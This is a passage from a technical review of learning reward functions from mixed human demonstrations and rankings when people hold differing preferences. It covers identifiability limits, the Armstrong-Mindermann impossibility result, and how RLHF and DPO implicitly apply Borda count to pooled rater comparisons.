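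### Five modes, and the wrong number of modes

Myers and colleagues also ran a simulation with five modes, a harder case than two, using 1,110 artificial trajectories with three features each. Most trajectories were nearly alike and a few were very different from one another, so random queries often contained trajectories that were hard to tell apart. Over 250 runs, selecting queries by information gain did much better than the alternatives, both in recovering the weights and in predicting rankings. This result goes beyond the theory they cite, which guarantees that rankings of six trajectories are enough to identify the modes only when there are at most two.

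They then kept the five true modes but fitted models with one, three, five or seven. The models with five and seven modes predicted rankings best, and only the model with one mode was significantly worse. Choosing too many modes therefore seems safer than choosing too few.

The same result casts doubt on the paper's suggestion to find the true number of modes by fitting models of several sizes. If three, five and seven modes predict about equally well, the predictions do not show which number is right. A model can also predict well when its individual modes are wrong, because a model with three modes must combine at least some of the five true rewards.

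### Demonstrations as a starting point for one reward

Myers and colleagues suggest using demonstrations to reduce the number of rankings, but leave this for future work. A method for a single reward already existed. Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced DemPref, which uses demonstrations to form a rough belief about the reward and comparisons to refine it. In the extended version by Bıyık and colleagues, the belief after demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξ_L and answers x₁, …, x_T is

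P(ω | all data) ∝ P(ω) exp(β_D ω · Σ Φ(ξ_l)) Π P(x_t | Q_t, ω),

with the sum over demonstrations and the product over answers. The exponential term favours rewards that score the demonstrations highly. The constant β_D controls how much the learner trusts them. Bıyık and colleagues usually set it to 0.02, compared with 1 for comparisons, so a demonstration has only a gentle influence on the belief.

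Even so, one demonstration replaced many comparisons in simulation. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, DemPref estimated the reward as well as a learner without demonstrations did after 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in LunarLander and 20 in a reaching task for the Fetch arm. Three demonstrations were better than one in LunarLander and, at least early on, in the driving task. In the reaching task, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and that several poor ones can make the learner confident about the wrong reward.

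They also argue that demonstrations should come before questions, because questions can then be chosen in light of the demonstrations, while a demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives. Their theorem is that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse. The argument is clear for a single question, but in a series, the question that is best now could in principle leave worse questions for later. In simulations, starting with demonstrations was consistently better, but only slightly.

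In a study with 15 people and a real Fetch robot, Bıyık and colleagues compared learning from five demonstrations with DemPref, which used one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. Participants judged that DemPref produced better behaviour, and more of them wanted to use it again. Some robots trained only on demonstrations had learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that they did not reach for the goal in a new test. However, participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use, and several complained that each question took about 45 seconds to generate. Some questions were also hard to answer because they were generated by volume removal.

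*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a more recent method, which decides separately for each feature whether to trust the demonstrations. In the paper's example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee keeps the cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it gets to another person. DemPref would treat this inattention as evidence that the distance to people hardly matters. The newer method starts with a Gaussian belief based on the demonstrations. It keeps this belief for features the teacher handled consistently, flattens it for features the teacher neglected, and concentrates it near zero for features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. A statistical test of the demonstrations identifies the neglected features, and a language model identifies the irrelevant ones.

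The remaining uncertainty is then mostly about neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads to questions about those features. The robot also tells the person which features to concentrate on. In simulations with a robot arm, using the edited belief did up to 30.8% better than standard active preference learning when there were few questions. In a user study, the edited belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and they worked best together.

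The method assumes one reward, but the problem it addresses could be worse with several. If two people want the same thing but neglect different features, their demonstrations would differ, and a mixture might give them separate modes.

### One hidden mode for all of a person's records

With several reward modes, the learner has to decide which demonstrations and answers come from the same mode, so it cannot simply use the demonstrations to form a starting belief about a single reward. If it knows which records came from the same person, and that person has one stable aim, those records all share a hidden mode.

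Suppose person i gives a set of demonstrations D_i and ranks the trajectories in queries Q_i1, Q_i2, and so on, with answers x_i1, x_i2, …. The likelihood of all the data is then

P(all data | θ) = Π Σ α_m [Π P(ξ | R_m)] [Π P(x_it | Q_it, R_m)].

The outer product runs over people and the sum over modes. Inside the brackets, the left product runs over the demonstrations in D_i and the right product over the person's answers. This formula is derived from the choice models above and is not a published method. It assumes that a person's records are independent of each other once we know the person's mode.

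If each person gives only one demonstration, the formula becomes the earlier mixture model that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fit with EM. If each gives only one ranking, it becomes the mixture of Plackett-Luce models. With one mode, it becomes DemPref with a full model of the demonstrations. The mixing weight α_m is now the share of people with mode m, however many records each supplies.

Linking a driver's records helps because several pieces of weak evidence can together identify the driver's mode with more confidence than any one of them. Suppose half the drivers are timid and half aggressive. A driver gives one demonstration that is twice as probable under the timid mode, and three rankings that are each three times as probable under it. The demonstration alone gives the timid mode a probability of 67%, and each ranking alone gives it 75%. All four records together give odds of 2 × 3 ×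 3 × 3 = 54 to 1, or a probability of 98%.

EM can fit this model with a small change. The product of the two brackets for person i takes the place of the probability of a single demonstration, so the E step gives each person one responsibility, z_im, that covers all of their records. The M step again sets α_m to the average of z_im, and chooses ω_m to maximise

Σ z_im [Σ log P(ξ | R_m) + Σ log P(x_it | Q_it, R_m)],

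where the outer sum runs over people and the inner sums over each person's demonstrations and answers. Demonstrations and rankings thus help to determine the same reward. A Bayesian learner could instead put the joint likelihood into the Metropolis-Hastings procedure and choose queries by information gain as before.

The Boltzmann probability of a demonstration has a denominator that sums over all feasible trajectories, but DemPref keeps only the numerator, exp(β_D R_m(ξ)). The denominator depends on the reward, so omitting it is an approximation even with one mode. With several modes, omitting it can make a demonstration count as evidence for the wrong one. Suppose there are only two trajectories, A and B, and β_D = 1. Mode 1 gives them rewards of 3 and 2, and mode 2 gives them 0 and 1. Someone demonstrates B. The numerators are e² for mode 1 and e¹ for mode 2, which favour mode 1 by 2.7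 to 1, even though A has the higher reward under mode 1. With the denominators, the probability of B is 0.27 under mode 1 and 0.73 under mode 2, which favours mode 2 by the same ratio. The denominator is easy to compute for a fixed collection such as the 351 Fetch trajectories, but not for unrestricted movement.

Linking a person's records also does harm when their aim changes. Suppose a driver demonstrates a timid drive in the morning and ranks trajectories that evening while in a hurry. The demonstration favours the timid mode by 9 to 1, and the ranking favours the aggressive mode by 9 to 1. Linking the two records cancels these preferences, so the driver gets a responsibility of one half for each mode. The M step then trains each reward on both records, each with a weight of one half. Linking only records from the same session would avoid this, provided the aim stays the same throughout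 the session.

Biased demonstrations can cause a person's rankings to train the wrong mode. For example, some people want a car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. If such a person's demonstration favours the aggressive mode by 20 to 1, and each of their rankings favours the timid mode by 3 to 1, it takes three rankings to outweigh the demonstration. Until then, most of the weight of their rankings goes to training the aggressive mode. A small β_D reduces this risk, but it also reduces the benefit of good demonstrations.

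### What newer methods combine

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces PREC, the closest published precedent for a shared hidden mode. PREC learns from users who label short pieces of robot movement as good or bad, and it uses no demonstrations or rankings. For each user and each cluster, it multiplies the probabilities of all the user's labels under that cluster, then computes responsibilities as in the E step above. A company that sells powered exoskeletons may have to validate every policy before use, so it may prefer a few policies to one for each customer. PREC therefore lets the company choose the number of clusters and trains one policy for each.

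PREC differs from ordinary EM in the M step, where it gives each user a weight of 1 in their most probable cluster and a small weight ν in every other cluster. If ν = 0.1 and a user's responsibilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the weights become 1 and 0.1. These weights keep the clusters distinct and prevent a cluster with few users from overfitting their labels. In four simulated walking and running tasks, PREC grouped users more accurately than the alternatives. When labels were scarce and noisy, its policies also did better than both a single shared policy and separate policies for each user on three measures of overall user welfare.

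Other methods drop the assumption of a single reward function but do not track which records come from the same person. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward models on conflicting comparisons and combines them with weights that depend on the trajectory. This made predictions more robust in simulated robot tasks, but trajectory weights do not show which person holds which preference. For language models, *MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models whose weights depend on the prompt.

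Most work on combining kinds of feedback learns only one reward function. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) convert comparisons and ranked demonstrations into partial orderings, which rank some trajectories above others but need not rank them all. Their method, LEOPARD, can also learn from examples of what not to do. With limited feedback, it outperformed earlier methods by a significant margin, and using several kinds of feedback was often better than using one. *MAVRL* (2026) gives each kind of feedback its own likelihood, so the kinds don't have to be weighted by hand in training. These likelihoods could in principle go inside a sum over modes, as the two in the joint formula do.

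*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to combining different people with different kinds of data. Its method learns a shared measure of how well behaviour fits each value, then learns a separate value system for each agent from that agent's own choices. It therefore does not need to discover hidden groups, but it cannot use data from similar agents to fill gaps.

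Knowing who gave each answer would also improve the choice of questions. Myers and colleagues cannot choose who answers the next query, so they average over the modes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of preference learning, describes methods that choose both the comparison and the person to ask. In the joint model, a learner could put a question about the timid reward to someone whose earlier records are clearly timid. For a new person, *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) chooses questions by how much they should reveal about which of several known types the person is.

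None of these methods fits several hidden rewards to demonstrations and rankings together, so the benefit of the joint likelihood is untested. The Fetch study could test it if each participant placed the banana once by remote control before ranking any videos. The experimenters could then measure how many rankings that demonstration saves.

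## What the data can and cannot settle

Linking a person's records makes better use of limited data, but no amount of data can distinguish between two explanations that predict exactly the same records. A quantity is identifiable if the probabilities of all possible observations determine it, so that unlimited data would reveal it.

### Two households with the same comparisons

Suppose 70% of a household's members prefer the top shelf to the middle one and the middle one to the bottom one, and in either comparison they choose the shelf they prefer nine times out of ten. The other 30% have the opposite reward. A random member then chooses top over middle with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and middle over bottom with the same probability. Between top and bottom, each group chooses the shelf it prefers with odds of 81 to 1, so a random member chooses top with probability 0.695.

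In a second household, 40% of members share the reward of the first household's majority, and the other 60% are indifferent. A randomly chosen member picks top over middle with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5, which is again 0.66, and the other two probabilities also match. In general, if someone with the majority's reward chooses an option with probability p, a random member of the first household chooses it with probability 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which equals the second household's 0.4p + 0.3. The two households therefore cannot be distinguished from pairwise comparisons by unknown members, even with more shelves. Yet a robot that always uses the top shelf would disappoint 30% of the first household and nobody in the second.

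Rankings do reveal the difference between the two households. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the order bottom, middle, top makes up 24% of the rankings in the first and 10% in the second.

### Strict and generic identifiability

A mixture model is identifiable in the strict sense if no two mixtures give the same data unless they differ only in how the modes are numbered. It is generically identifiable if there are exceptions but they have measure zero, which means that a mixture picked at random has probability zero of being one.

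Zhao, Piech and Xia published bounds in 2016 for full rankings of K items from a mixture of M modes. If K is 2M − 1 or less, the rankings leave some mixtures undetermined. If M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, the model is generically identifiable, meaning that the distribution of rankings determines almost all mixtures. Rankings of six items therefore allow two modes, and rankings of eight allow six. The earlier five-mode simulation exceeded the two-mode limit for six items. The theorem does not rule out recovering more modes.

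Comparisons of two items carry less information, and for a long time nobody knew whether they could identify even two modes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models over at least five items is generically identifiable from such comparisons, even if every comparison comes from an unknown person. Four items are enough if the data are full rankings or choices of a favourite from three.

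Pairwise comparisons need at least five items to determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry modes. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair's preference probability gives one equation. Each mode has n − 1 unknown reward differences, and the mixing weight is also unknown, so there are 2n − 1 unknowns. Four items give only six equations for seven unknowns. Five items give ten equations for nine unknowns, which makes a unique solution possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the equations are not linear.

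Zhang and colleagues rule out further solutions by first rewriting the equations as polynomials. For one mixture over five items, they use computer algebra to check that only that mixture, with its modes in either order, solves its equations. A theorem from algebraic geometry then extends the result to almost all mixtures. Further items add equations that are easy to solve once the first five items have determined the other unknowns.

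The two households are an exception because the two groups in the first household have exactly opposite rewards. Such exceptions have measure zero in the space of all mixtures, but they can still matter because opposition is a common form of disagreement. Near an exception, the modes are identifiable in principle, but identifying them takes a very large amount of data. For example, if the minority in the first household chose its preferred shelf eight times out of nine instead of nine out of ten, the probability of "top over middle" would be 0.663 instead of 0.660. It would take about 80,000 answers to that question for the gap to reach two standard errors.

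The theorem also assumes exactly two modes and perfectly known probabilities. Zhang and colleagues leave open how many answers a learner needs and whether it can compute the modes in reasonable time.

### What the choice model contributes

Anonymous comparisons do not show which answers came from the same person. The Bradley-Terry formula compensates by restricting how the probabilities for different pairs can combine. With a single reward, the odds multiply along a chain. If 66% prefer top to middle and 66% prefer middle to bottom, the odds are 1.94 to 1 at each step, so the odds for top over bottom should be 3.77 to 1, or 79%. The figure for both households is 69.5%, so the learner can reject a single Bradley-Terry reward and look for a mixture.

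This inference is reliable only if the formula is correct. Suppose that everyone in a third household has the majority's reward but answers carelessly, choosing at random 60% of the time. Each member then picks an option with probability 0.4p + 0.3, as in the other two households. A learner that rules out such carelessness will find a second mode, even though everyone in this household has the same reward.

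Cyclic preferences raise the same problem. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A mixture can reproduce one. If equal thirds of a group rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. But a single person whose standards depend on which two options they are comparing could give the same answers, and the mixture's modes would then not describe real groups.

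### A question answered 50-50

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, drop the choice model and ask what the answers to a single question can reveal. Suppose people split evenly between two options. They may all be answering at random, half may firmly prefer one option and half the other, or none may have a preference and they picked one only because the form required it. A system should average out the noise in the first case, adapt to each person in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

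In their model, each person has a stable type. A type has some probability of having no preference on the question, in which case a forced answer is a fair coin toss. If we score the first option as +1 and the second as −1, each type also has an average answer m, between −1 and 1. Three numbers then describe the population:

- μ, the average of m over people;
- τ, the variance of m over people, which measures lasting disagreement;
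- u, the share of responses that express no preference.

(The paper writes α for u, but α already stands for the mixing weights here.)

If each forced answer comes from an unknown person, the first option wins with probability (1 + μ)/2, so the data determine only μ. For any μ, u and τ can take any values that satisfy u ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − u − μ². For instance, if 58% choose the first option, μ is 0.16 and τ could be anything from 0 to 0.97.

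Two changes to the questionnaire separate the possibilities: repeating the question to the same person, as suggested earlier, and letting people abstain. The table shows what each change would reveal about a question with a 50-50 split.

| Reason for the split | Same person's two answers differ | People who abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting split between people | 0% | 0% |
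| No preference, forced to answer | 50% | 100% |

Repeated questions measure τ exactly. Two answers differ when their product is −1, so the probability that they differ is (1 − E)/2, where E is the average product. For two different people, E is μ². For one person asked twice, E is the average of m², which equals μ² + τ. Therefore

P(two people differ) − P(one person's answers differ) = (1 − μ²)/2 − (1 − μ² − τ)/2 = τ/2.

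We can check this on the earlier household, which splits 60 to 40 between the top and bottom shelves and whose members name the shelf they want nine times out of ten. m is 0.8 for 60% of members and −0.8 for the others. So μ is 0.16, the average of m² is 0.64, and τ = 0.64 − 0.0256 = 0.614. Two different members disagree 48.7% of the time, and one member asked twice gives different answers 18% of the time. The gap is 30.7 percentage points, which is half of τ.

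The identity assumes that a person's two answers are independent once we know their type. Somebody who remembers the first answer and repeats it to seem consistent would make noise look like a lasting preference. If a driver answers both questions while in the same hurry, the hurry counts as part of the lasting difference between drivers, but if the second question comes a week later, it counts as noise. Letting people abstain doesn't separate noise from preference any better if some of them abstain to save effort.

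Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated answers, generated from the model that their theorems assume. In their main test, a learner that had only single anonymous answers did little better than chance at choosing the right response, and only a learner with both repeats and abstentions reliably chose it. This took 512 single answers to each question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with the option to abstain. The theoretical guarantee requires far more data, about 36,000 single answers and 9,100 repeated pairs for one question at this test's settings and 95% confidence. If each pair of options appears only a few times in a data set, a learner would need to share information between questions, which again requires a model.

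A large τ shows that people differ in a lasting way on one question, but identifying a reward mode also requires knowing which answers to different questions belong together. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis studied this problem in 2025. According to Saravanan and colleagues, this work showed that binary comparisons are insufficient to identify hidden preference types in the setting it studied, whereas ternary or ranking-based answers can make them identifiable.

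This need not contradict the theorem about two Bradley-Terry modes, which holds within a narrow family of models and allows exceptions. Rankings link several comparisons to one mode. Without such links, the learner has to infer which comparisons come from the same mode from the exact shape of the choice formula. The proof by Zhao, Piech and Xia also depends on such links, since it requires at least three comparisons from the same type of user.

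### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even if the learner sorts every record into the correct mode, many rewards explain each mode's records equally well. These rewards may differ by an added constant, which is harmless within a mode.

The data cannot determine the scale of the rewards. Choice probabilities depend on β times the reward, so doubling the reward and halving β leaves them unchanged. If one group's fitted rewards differ by 4 between two shelves and another group's differ by 1, the first group may care more about the choice, or it may answer more carefully (a higher β). Any rule that adds or averages rewards across groups therefore needs a common scale from another source.

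Demonstrations leave the reward even more ambiguous, because they show only what people did in the situations they met. A driver who always takes the coast road may like the sea or may want the fastest route. As long as the coast road is the fastest, the two rewards give the same probabilities, so the responsibilities in EM don't distinguish them either. If roadworks slow down the coast road, drivers who like the sea will stay on it and drivers in a hurry will switch to another road, so what looked like one mode becomes two. The number of modes in a data set depends partly on which situations the data cover.

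This kind of ambiguity shrinks as the situations become more varied and as more people demonstrate, even if they are not very good. Kim and colleagues prove that an imperfect demonstrator rules out further rewards if they spend enough time on actions nobody has shown before and their declared shortfall is small enough. When rewards are scaled to add up to 1 over all states and actions, a shortfall below a/Z is sufficient, where Z is the number of state-action pairs the earlier demonstrators covered and a is the share of time the new one spends outside them.

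In a one-step version of the shelf task, suppose a perfect demonstrator always chooses the top shelf. This shows only that no shelf has a higher reward than the top one, whose reward could be as high as 1. Now suppose a second person always chooses the middle shelf and falls short of the best possible reward by at most 0.1. The condition holds because a and Z are both 1. The middle shelf's reward must now be within 0.1 of the top shelf's, and the top shelf's reward can be at most 0.55.

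No number of demonstrators can rule out the constant reward, which here gives every shelf one third, so the learner must exclude it using a rule that does not come from the behaviour.

### When the planner is unknown as well

All of this assumes that people pursue their rewards reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which covers everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including skill, habits and biases. The person's policy is then π = p(R). An observer sees π and has to work out both p and R.

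Even an observer who knows the environment and the person's policy completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, cannot rule out any reward function. For any reward R, the behaviour is consistent with a planner that ignores R and always returns the observed policy π. Somebody who puts a banana on the top shelf may want it there and choose well, want it anywhere else and reliably choose the worst option, or want nothing and act from habit.

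Whatever policy a machine follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible. Suppose that under one reward the best policy earns V and the worst earns W. A policy that earns v loses V − v compared with the best. If the true reward is the negative of this one, the policy loses v − W. The two losses add up to V − W, so one of them must be at least half of V − W.

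The usual remedy for such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and argue that this doesn't help. A program that produces a planner p and reward R that fit the policy π can also produce π, by applying p to R. A few more instructions turn π into an absurd pair, such as "no reward, and a habit of doing π" or "a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does, and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward". The absurd pairs are therefore always almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Similarly, a few instructions turn (p, R) into the opposite pair (−p, −R), in which the person has the opposite aims and pursues them as badly as possible.

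A difference of "a few instructions" may matter more than it seems to, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program. Ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less probable, so such a prior could favour the sensible pair over its opposite by a wide margin. But which of the two is shorter depends on the programming language, for instance on whether its basic operation is to maximise or to minimise, and an advantage that comes from the language is not evidence about the person.

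The argument against the sensible pair also requires this pair to be much more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. They argue that a realistic planner would have to specify the size of every human bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate or for wine. They add that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even with the order of the questions. These are good reasons to expect a long program, but they don't prove that one is needed.

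The impossibility result holds for a learner that assumes nothing about planning, but every method described so far assumes something about it. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the product βR, which stays the same if β and R both change sign. Requiring β to be positive is enough to exclude the person who wants the opposite of everything they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative, because it defines what counts as acting well and no observation could establish it. They conclude that learners need normative assumptions, and that people must already share many of them, since people often agree about each other's mistakes.

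### A bias that looks like a mode

A positive β allows for random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. Suppose a student has ten evenings to revise for an exam. Revising takes 1 unit of effort and is worth 5 units if done on the first evening, with the value falling by 0.2 for each evening of delay. The student counts everything after today at half its value.

On the first evening, revising now seems worth 5/2 − 1 = 1.5, and revising tomorrow seems worth (4.8 − 1)/2 = 1.9. Tomorrow looks better by 0.4, as it does on each of the next eight evenings. On the tenth, the only alternative is not to revise at all, so the student revises.

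A student without this bias would revise on the first evening unless revision was worth less than the effort. A learner that allows only for random slips therefore treats the first nine evenings as strong evidence that this student doesn't value revision. The inferred reward is wrong, but it correctly predicts nine evenings out of ten. The true and inferred rewards would predict very different behaviour if someone offered the student a way to commit to revising early, but the recordings contain no such offer.

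A mixture makes the mistake harder to notice. A model that lets the aim switch between evenings can fit an "avoid work" mode to the first nine and a "revise" mode to the tenth. It will predict the behaviour of other students with the same bias very well, so a test on held-out data would support it. A tutoring system that acted on the first mode would then help students put off work they want to get done.

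One reply is to include the bias in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann describe 2015 work in which Evans and colleagues inferred a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and discounting the near future too steeply. This works for biases that someone has thought of and written down. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe attempts to learn the planner, either by supervised learning or by starting from the Boltzmann model and adapting it to systematic errors. These attempts need their own normative assumptions, for example that people are close to rational.

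### Shared task and personal strategy

Another reply uses the differences between people. If several people do the same job in different ways, what they have in common may be the job, and what differs may be personal. REPRESENT, a method that Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, developed for robots, writes the reward behind strategy i as

R_i = R₀ + w_i R̃_i,

where R₀ is the shared task reward, R̃_i is the part specific to the strategy, and w_i is a chosen weight.

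The method first learns a rough reward and policy from each strategy's demonstrations. It then adds increasing amounts of random noise to each policy, records how performance falls, and fits a smooth curve to the results. The curve lets the learner extrapolate to behaviour better than the demonstrations. Finally, neural networks learn R₀ and every R̃_i together. The training objective favours matching the curves, keeping the strategy parts small, and distinguishing each strategy's demonstrations from the others using that strategy's reward.

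On two simulated robots with two strategies each, the learned task reward, which the strategies share, had correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 with the true one. D-REX, an earlier method that learns one reward from all the demonstrations, reached 0.65 and 0.78. On the running cheetah, the demonstrations earned 1,208 on average, and a policy trained on the shared reward earned 3,540. On the one-legged hopper, the improvement was smaller, from 1,393 to 1,692. The policy for one of the hopper's strategies earned 2,893, so training on the shared reward alone did not always produce the best policy for the task.

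In a simulated kitchen, the experimenters steered a robot arm by keyboard to move a kettle, pushing either its body or its handle. The score measured how far the kettle was from its target, and zero was the best possible score. The demonstrations scored −123 and −174, and the policy trained on the shared reward scored −106. The policies for the separate strategies were only slightly better than the demonstrations.

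These results show that the split can be useful, but the data do not determine it. We could add any function to R₀ and subtract it from every w_i R̃_i without changing any R_i. The penalty on large strategy parts picks out one answer. If that penalty were squared and acted alone with equal weights, R₀ would be the average of the R_i. A mistake that all the demonstrators share would then count as part of the task.

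Opposite aims cause a different problem. If half the users want the banana on the top shelf and half want it on the bottom, the average rates the two shelves equally, as does the single reward fitted to the invented household. The decomposition makes sense for the kettle because everyone agrees where it should go, but users disagree about where the banana should go.

REPRESENT relies on the normative assumptions that noise makes behaviour worse and that whatever people share is the goal. The first assumption excludes people who pursue the opposite of their aims, because random actions would improve their results. The method also requires labels showing which strategy each demonstration belongs to, and Xue and colleagues name inferring these labels as future work. They tested the method only in simulation, with two strategies in most cases and three in one.

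### What a recovered mode stands for

A mode that fits the data may be a value, a technique, a bias, a limit on what someone can do, or a way of understanding the question. Saravanan and colleagues similarly point out that lasting disagreement may come from different values or from different interpretations of the task. To tell these explanations apart, the learner has to change something other than the reward and see whether the choice changes too.

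Suppose one mode in the household's demonstrations always puts the banana on the bottom shelf. Each of the following explanations suggests its own test.

| Possible reason for using the bottom shelf | What would change the choice |
|---|---|
| They want the banana there | None of the changes below |
| They cannot reach the top shelf | Letting the robot do the lifting |
| They do not know that the top shelf has room | Telling them |
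| They are in a hurry today | Asking on another day |
| They think the task is to keep fruit away from cooked food | Explaining the task differently |

The second row shows an advantage of rankings over demonstrations. If a person can't reach the top shelf, the Boltzmann formula shouldn't include it among their options, and a learner that includes it will wrongly infer that they prefer the other shelves. Rankings avoid this error because everyone chooses from the same set of robot videos, whatever their own reach.

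The tests also need normative assumptions, although these are easier to state and dispute than assumptions about planning in general. Telling somebody that the top shelf has room is a fair test if we think informed choices are a better guide to what people want, and if the way we tell them doesn't push them towards an answer. Asking on another day settles little unless we decide whether the hurried choice or the relaxed one should count, and for some purposes both should.

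The answer affects what the robot should do with the mode. If the person wants the banana on the bottom shelf, the robot should put it there. If they use the bottom shelf only because they can't reach the top one, the robot should use the top shelf, even though none of their demonstrations ends there.

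## Pooled preferences in language-model training

Chatbot developers usually pool comparisons from many raters, without telling the learner who made each one, and fit a single reward to the pool. Where the raters disagree, this reward has to favour some of them over others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that fitting a reward this way amounts to using a voting rule, even if the developers meant to stay neutral.

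### Training with and without a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see a prompt x with two responses and choose one. The developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward r(x, y) to the choices. They then train the language model, which is the policy π(y | x), to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − η KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the model before this training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and η sets the price of moving. (Most papers write β for η, but β already stands for how closely choices follow reward here.) The best policy has a simple form:

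π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/η).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula to avoid training a separate reward model. As Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) explain in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, one can solve it for the reward:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = η log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − η log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)].

Substituting the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of every choice in terms of the policy alone. DPO adjusts the policy to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Every policy therefore has an implied reward, and pooling affects this reward in the same way as it affects a separately fitted reward.

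### Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single reward fitted to enough comparisons ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

The result follows from the condition for the best fit. If the reward can take any value for each response, the likelihood is highest when, for every response a,

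Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b), with both sums over the alternatives b,

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward difference of d. The fitted reward thus gets the average win rate of each response right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. The left side rises with r(a), so a response with a higher average win rate receives a higher reward.

If all raters share one reward, Borda count ranks the responses as that reward does. It also gives the same order as the average reward if disagreement acts like random noise that affects every response alike. The two orders can differ when a few people care a lot and many care a little. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income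 students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information is worth 10 units to each of the 20% of users who need it and −1 unit to each of the others. Including it gains 1.2 units per user on average, but 80% of comparisons go against it, so the fitted reward favours leaving it out.

### The medium-length summary

Borda count can also choose a response that hardly anyone wants much. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths:

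| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Type A chooses a long summary over a medium one 95% of the time. Types B and C each choose the medium one 73% of the time, so medium wins 50.3% of all comparisons with long. It beats short by the same margin, and short and long tie. Medium therefore has the highest Borda score but the lowest average reward.

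The margin is tiny, but a policy that maximises the fitted reward would write only medium-length summaries. With η = 0.1 and a reference model that uses all three lengths equally, DPO would write medium-length summaries 36% of the time, while the best policy for the average reward would write them 2% of the time.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives the raters see. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the users give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. It wins 50.2% of direct comparisons with the first, but against the third response it wins only 52%, while the first wins 57%. Borda count therefore ranks the second response above the first if the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but below it at 4%. Even unlimited data would not remove this effect, because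 it comes from the mix of alternatives rather than chance.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often sampling matters with realistic disagreements by estimating rewards for groups of respondents to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer appears as an alternative altered the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For a question about buying an electric vehicle, the Borda winner was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party. The figures are only a rough guide to RLHF, because the respondents were describing themselves rather than judging a chatbot, and they never compared pairs of answers.

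Raters can also gain by lying, a known weakness of Borda count. A type A user who worries that medium summaries will win could claim to prefer short ones to medium ones. This lowers the average win rate of medium summaries and helps long ones rank first.

### A range of scores for each response

An early remedy, from 2023, gives each response a distribution of scores. In one version of distributional preference learning, response a has a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation s(a), and

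P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. A wide distribution indicates that raters' opinions of the response depend on something the learner cannot see. It stays wide however much data arrives, because it represents disagreement and not the learner's own uncertainty.

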